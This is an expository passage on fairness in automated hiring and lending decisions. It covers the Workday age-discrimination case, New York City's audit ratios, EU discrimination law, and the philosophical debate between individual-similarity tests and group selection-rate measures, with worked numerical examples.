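The best-known American case about hiring software relies on the group test. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software, and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday itself in 2023. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday may act as the employers' agent when its software rejects candidates. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because his complaint did not support an inference of intent.

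In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The common question was whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants, which the ruling did not decide. Evidence for the first step would be the selection rates for applicants above and below 40. A swap test would address a narrower question, and only if the software receives age or something that reveals it, such as a graduation year.

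The dismissal of the intent claims shows why the group test matters to outsiders. An applicant can't resubmit the same résumé with a different age and see Workday's score, but many rejected applicants can together ask a court for the selection rates. If the court also orders access to the model, the applicants could run the swap test and use any changed results as evidence of disparate treatment.

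The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII doesn't cover the age claim in this case, which falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. But the age claim has other weaknesses. Employers can defend a disparity by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts outside California have also ruled that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute.

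### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires the ratio but not a swap test. An employer that uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor examine it within the year before use and publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations such as Hispanic women.

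Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without violating that law. A rejected applicant might still use the published figure in a Title VII case.

Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median, which is the same as setting the pass mark at the median. This can be misleading, as the earlier hiring-test example shows. With group averages of 60 and 55, standard deviations of 10 and equal numbers of applicants, the median is 57.5. About 60% of the privileged group and 40% of the unprivileged group score above it, so the employer would publish a ratio of 0.67. If it then interviews only people who score above 70, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.42.

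A company that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data. The composition part of the ratio depends on who applies, so the published ratio may not describe the company's own applicants. The law covers neither age nor disability, so an audit under it would not have covered Mobley's main question.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, because of race or ethnic origin, than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow comparison with a hypothetical person, so the definition is close to the swap test. Direct discrimination does not require intent, so a flip fits European law better than Title VII. In *Test-Achats* (2011),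 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics, much as the US Supreme Court had rejected the pension deductions in *Manhart*.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A disparate-impact ratio can provide the group comparison this requires, but the directive contains no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold.

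A Bulgarian case, *CHEZ* (2015), shows how a practice based on location can be hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. An electricity company placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them, and at under two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained, and the Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive. It told the Bulgarian court to treat the practice as direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons linked to the residents' ethnicity, and otherwise to consider whether it was indirect discrimination. Changing the shopkeeper's recorded ethnicity would not have lowered her meter, because the company set meter heights by district.

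## Whether the disagreement is a conflict of principle

A court can apply a group test to one claim and an individual test to the next without deciding whether the two express compatible ideas of fairness. Researchers who want a model to satisfy both have to face that question, and they disagree about it. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that the two kinds of fairness share an ethical motivation but often place conflicting constraints on a model, whereas *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) treats them as complementary. The argument for a conflict goes like this:

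1. A fair decision-maker treats people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision.
2. A fair decision-maker does not let one group fare much worse than another.
3. In some populations, no useful rule does both.
4. In those populations, one of the two principles must give way.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject or qualify one of the premises.

### Treating like people alike

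Dwork and colleagues turned the principle of like treatment into a formula in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Someone first has to assign each pair of applicants, x and y, a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much they differ in relevant ways. If M(x) is the chance that the model approves x, the model must satisfy

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ distance(x, y)

for every pair. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. If wealth shouldn't count, the distance between them might be 0.01. A model that gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70% violates the condition, because 0.2 is more than 0.01.

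*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes this condition as a generalisation of causal discrimination, which Themis estimates by swapping attributes. If the distance ignores sex, a record and its swapped copy are at distance 0, so they must have the same chance of approval. The condition also covers two applicants with slightly different incomes, whom the swap test never compares. But if the distance depends on sex, a model can meet the condition and still fail the swap test.

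Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that if applicants' features vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition are to approve everyone or to refuse everyone, because any cutoff separates two people who are almost identical. A bank with an ordinary credit threshold therefore breaks the exact form of the condition even before it tries to equalise approval rates. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model decide partly at random, so that the chance of approval rises gradually.

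### When like treatment leaves unequal rates

Dwork and colleagues also worked out when their condition guarantees similar selection rates. Suppose an auditor pairs the members of two equally large groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This average is called the earthmover distance. Under their condition, the chances of approval within each pair can differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' selection rates can differ by at most the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues prove that some model satisfying the condition has a gap that large. Treating similar people similarly therefore guarantees nearly equal selection rates only if the groups' relevant features have similar distributions.

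They give an example in which the distributions are very different. A lender has a good loan offer and a worse one, and wants to advertise the good one to people with high credit scores. With 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Low scores | High scores | See the good offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 810 | 90% |

The lender treats everyone with the same score level alike, yet the gap between the groups is 80 percentage points. Let p_L and p_H be the chances of seeing the good offer with a low and a high score. If the lender ignores group membership, the gap is 0.8(p_H − p_L), which is zero only if credit scores make no difference to the offer. Dwork and colleagues call solutions that treat everyone the same trivial, because they ignore what the lender wants.

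This supports the premise that no useful rule does both, but only if the rates must be exactly equal. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the lender could show the good offer to everyone with a high score and to about 76% of people with low scores. Credit scores would still affect who sees the offer, though much less than the lender would like.

Requiring equal selection rates can also reduce accuracy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that it forces a large error on at least one group if the groups' true outcomes differ enough. If 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay, and a bank approves the same share r of both, it misclassifies at least |r − 0.6| of the first group and |r − 0.3| of the second. These add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

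Xu and Strohmer's *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a more general result about the repair that gives every group the same distribution of predictions while changing the original predictions as little as possible. Unless the distributions were already equal, this repair violates Dwork's condition, even if the condition is loosened to let two people's predictions differ by any fixed multiple of the distance between them. Suppose a college predicts students' grades, and women's predictions are 0.2 points below men's at every percentile. With equal numbers of each, the repair gives everyone the average of the men's and women's predictions at their percentile. A man with an original prediction of 3.2 gets 3.1, and a woman with the same original prediction gets 3.3. Because their original predictions were the same, the distance between them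 was zero, so even the loosened condition requires their new predictions to be equal.

The repaired predictions can still meet a looser standard. This example passes if the college only requires that students whose original predictions were within 0.05 of each other end up within 0.25. Xu and Strohmer also argue that the repair treats similar people similarly, if "similar" means having the same rank within their own groups. Whether that is the right comparison depends on why the groups' predictions differ.

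### Reasons for wanting equal rates

The premise that groups should not fare very differently also requires explaining why they do. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) divides the path to a decision into four stages: a person's potential at birth, the abilities they actually develop, the measurements an employer sees, and the decision. Groups with equal potential can diverge at two points before the decision. Measurement bias occurs when a CV or test understates one group's abilities. "Life's bias" occurs when circumstances affect the abilities themselves, for example when members of a poorer group have to take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships.

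Measurement bias gives a clear reason to correct the decisions, since people shouldn't be disadvantaged by an error they didn't make. Hertweck and colleagues extend this reasoning to life's bias, because nobody chooses the circumstances they grow up in. But they don't think every difference that results from those circumstances is unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if this raises the children's test scores and is more common in some cultures than in others. On that view, an employer has no duty to cancel the effect.

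This suggests that an employer should equalise selection rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and the differences between them come from measurement bias or unjust circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues consider this rule the most natural moral reading of earlier work, but they reject it as a universal rule because of two counterexamples. They conclude that knowing whether the differences in features are just is not enough to decide whether to equalise the rates. The premise is therefore too strong as it stands, because unequal rates need an explanation but some explanations are acceptable.

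### Binns's case against a conflict

Binns argues that the individual and group measures do not express opposing principles at all. Both can serve an egalitarian aim, which is that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they couldn't control. They seem to conflict because researchers usually pair each kind of measure with a different, unstated assumption about where disparities come from. Once the assumption is explicit, either kind of measure can express it:

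| Assumed source of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity based on unadjusted features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity after adjusting for disadvantage | Equal selection rates |

Suppose a college concludes that one group's admission-test scores are 100 points lower because of the adversity its members face. It could aim for equal admission rates, or it could keep an individual standard and treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. A rejected applicant with a higher raw score could make the same complaint about either policy. If the college instead attributed the difference to how hard people chose to study, it would compare raw scores, or check only that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups.

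Binns is persuasive about the two families of measures, but the swap test and the disparate-impact ratio are particular members that are in opposite corners of the table. The swap test compares unadjusted records, so a college that added 100 points to one group's scores would fail it whenever the points decided an admission, however good the reason for adding them. Fleisher similarly criticizes methods that require the same result when a protected attribute is changed, because they can't count any affirmative action as fair. The ratio has the opposite limitation, since it counts a difference in rates against the college even if the difference came from free choices. An auditor who reports both numbers without explaining the disparity has applied conflicting assumptions to the same applicants.

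### Consistency and individual justice

Some people prefer individual fairness measures because they think everyone deserves to be judged on their own case. Legal philosophers call this idea individual or particularised justice, and Binns argues that it does not support those measures. The measures require consistency, meaning the same decision for two people with the same relevant features, whereas individual justice requires the decision-maker to look beyond those features because a general rule may not fit the person.

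Suppose a bank uses a model that refuses everyone with a short credit history. One applicant with a short history has paid her rent on time for ten years, but the form has no field for rent. The model is consistent, and it passes the swap test for sex if it ignores sex. But the bank has still judged her by the record of other people with short histories, which is a generalisation about a group, although not a legally protected one. A loan officer who asked about her rent might approve her and refuse someone with an identical form. That would be more just to her as an individual, even though applicants with the same recorded information would be treated less consistently.

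"Individual" in "individual fairness" describes the unit the auditor checks. No model that decides from a fixed list of features can fully satisfy individual justice, and Binns suggests that people who care most about it should reconsider using machine learning for such decisions.

### Fleisher's objections to similarity as a definition

Fleisher accepts that similar treatment is often important but denies that it defines fairness. One objection is that a model can treat similar people similarly and still treat all of them badly. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies Dwork's condition, yet students who could have succeeded there have a legitimate complaint.

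A defender could reply that this college is unjust or foolish, but not unfair. Ben-David and colleagues' definition of fairness supports this reply, because under it a decision about one person can be right or wrong, but is unfair only in comparison with decisions about others. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected student who called the policy unfair. This part of the dispute is largely about the meaning of "unfair". Under either meaning, a perfect score on an individual measure doesn't show that the decisions are acceptable. Nor does a perfect score on a group measure, since rejecting everyone also leaves no gap between groups.

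The example also shows that making a model consistent can do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe a set of similar people, only one of whom a model approves. The smallest change that makes the model consistent is to refuse that person too, which harms them and helps nobody.

Another objection is that the distances may reflect the prejudices of the people who judge similarity. Researchers have proposed asking panels of people which applicants are similar. A large panel would average out random errors but not a prejudice that most of its members share. Fleisher recommends checking the result with group measures, which can reveal biases that appear only in aggregate.

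Fleisher's strongest objection is that measuring similarity requires first deciding what is fair. One university might use a model that favours white applicants, where the preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another might add points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can choose distances between applicants that make its own model satisfy Dwork's condition. The second model is at least less unfair than the first, but similarity doesn't explain why.

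Dwork and colleagues knew that the distances involve social judgments, and wanted them to be public and open to revision. A defender can therefore say that the condition encodes a society's judgments about fairness and can be used to detect decisions that violate them. Fleisher finds this defense promising. The defense makes the condition a useful tool but gives up the claim that similarity explains what fairness is.

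The last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be the same distance from an ideal applicant as Claire both before and after the improvement. That is impossible if the improvement brought Claire closer to the ideal.

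This objection is less convincing because it treats distance as a measure of merit. Dwork and colleagues distinguish the two, and note that a distance based on several attributes isn't obviously a measure of quality. A committee could put Bridget and Claire far apart because they have different strengths, without ranking either above the other. The condition would then do little to constrain the choice between them, which seems right for a hard choice.

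### Which principle should give way

Someone can give priority to equal treatment without treating it as the whole definition of fairness. If equal treatment is necessary for fairness, a repair that violates it is unfair, whatever ratio it produces. Fleisher quotes the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who object that group measures protect groups but not the specific people in them. *The Fairness Field Guide* similarly describes group statistics as giving a guarantee to the "average" member of a marginalised group. If a bank refuses a woman because of her sex, she doesn't benefit when it approves another woman.

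Ben-David and colleagues add that two people are enough to prove a violation of Dwork's condition, whoever else applies, but no small set of people can prove that selection rates are unequal, because adding other applicants can remove the inequality. An individual standard therefore gives a rejected applicant a specific complaint that is easier for one person to bring, though not necessarily more serious than a large disparity.

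The argument for caring about group outcomes in themselves starts with patterns that no comparison between two people reveals. In the example of the two loan offers, a lender hostile to the minority could replace the worse offer with an insulting message. Everyone with a low score would see it, whatever their group, so the lender would still treat similar people alike. The message would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues use this example to show that their own condition can allow some unfair practices.

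As a compromise for such cases, they propose requiring equal rates and keeping the condition for pairs within each group, but relaxing it for pairs from different groups. This prevents a college from selecting minority students carelessly just to meet a target. However, they openly give up like treatment across groups, and so accept that the principles conflict.

### A group-blind lender and unequal credit histories

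Consider again the bank that approves everyone with a long credit history, and suppose that 600 of 1,000 men have one but only 300 of 1,000 women. Nobody's decision flips, and the ratio is 0.5. If the bank can make only 900 loans, it has at least two ways to reach 0.8:

| Policy | Men approved | Women approved | Loans to people with short histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 600 | 300 | 0 |
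| Group-blind lottery | 500 | 400 | 330 |
| Different rules for men and women | 500 | 400 | 100 |

In the lottery, anyone with a long history has a 63% chance of a loan and anyone with a short one has a 30% chance, regardless of sex. The lottery therefore satisfies both principles, but it refuses 330 people with long histories in favour of 330 with short ones. A rule that uses sex reduces that number to 100. Whether the lottery counts as "useful" depends on how much worse the extra loans to people with short histories are than the loans they replace.

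The right policy depends on why the histories differ, and Binns offers two possible explanations. One is that bank clerks gave men more time to repay before recording a missed payment. The records then understate women's reliability, and a woman with a short history may be as good a customer as a man with a long one. Treating similar customers alike therefore requires a correction, and so does concern for women as a group. The swap test would flag the correction even though both principles support it, which is a fault in the test.

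The other explanation is that women are more often single parents, with less predictable expenses. In that case the records are accurate, but the women's disadvantage may still be unjust. Binns holds that a man who loses a loan to a woman with a weaker record can't complain unless he denies the injustice. That doesn't seem to follow, because he could accept that the disparity is unjust and still ask why he should bear the burden of correcting it, instead of the bank or the state. An adjustment by sex would also help a childless woman with a steady income and do nothing for a single father.

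The bank could reduce this conflict by making allowances for single parents of either sex. Such a rule would pass the swap test, raise the women's approval rate if more of them are single parents, and bring the bank closer to judging people on their own circumstances. It would still cost money if those borrowers default more often, and someone would have to decide who should bear that cost. If the gap came only from free choices, the egalitarian argument would give the bank no reason to change its rule.

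### Flips that cancel between men and women

The bank with opposite rules approves men with long histories and women with short ones. It approves men and women at equal rates, but every decision would flip if the applicant's sex were changed. A refused woman with a long history can point to an approved man with the same history. The egalitarian reasons for wanting equal rates also support her, because she was refused a loan over a circumstance she didn't choose. The two principles agree that the bank treats her unfairly, but the ratio doesn't detect it.

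Some measures can detect both kinds of problem. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) uses inequality indices, and Wu and colleagues explain that such an index can separate unfairness between groups from unfairness within them. This bank could have no unfairness between men and women but a great deal within each sex.

Cancelling flips are not always wrong. In Dwork and colleagues' example of two cultures, the strongest candidates are scientists in the minority and finance graduates in the majority, so a well-informed employer might also use opposite rules for the two groups. Changing any applicant's recorded group would reverse the decision, and the flips could cancel exactly, but the employer would still be hiring the most talented people from both groups. If talent is the relevant similarity, this employer treats similar people alike even though it fails the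 swap test for every applicant. The bank could defend its two rules in the same way only if a long credit history were a good sign in a man and a bad one in a woman.
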